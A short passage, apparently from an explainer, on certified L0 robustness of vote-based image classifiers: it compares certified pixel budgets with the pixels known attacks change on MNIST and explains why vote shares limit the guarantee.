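The number of pixels certified can also be far smaller than the number that known attacks need to change. On 275 MNIST images, the best attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the vote, while the certified median was eight. A stronger attack might need fewer than 31, but the certificate can't rise much without information about the network beyond its vote shares. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) slightly refines the formula and proves that vote shares alone can't support a larger guarantee. For any larger pixel budget, there is some network with the same vote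 shares whose winning class would lose or tie after an attack.
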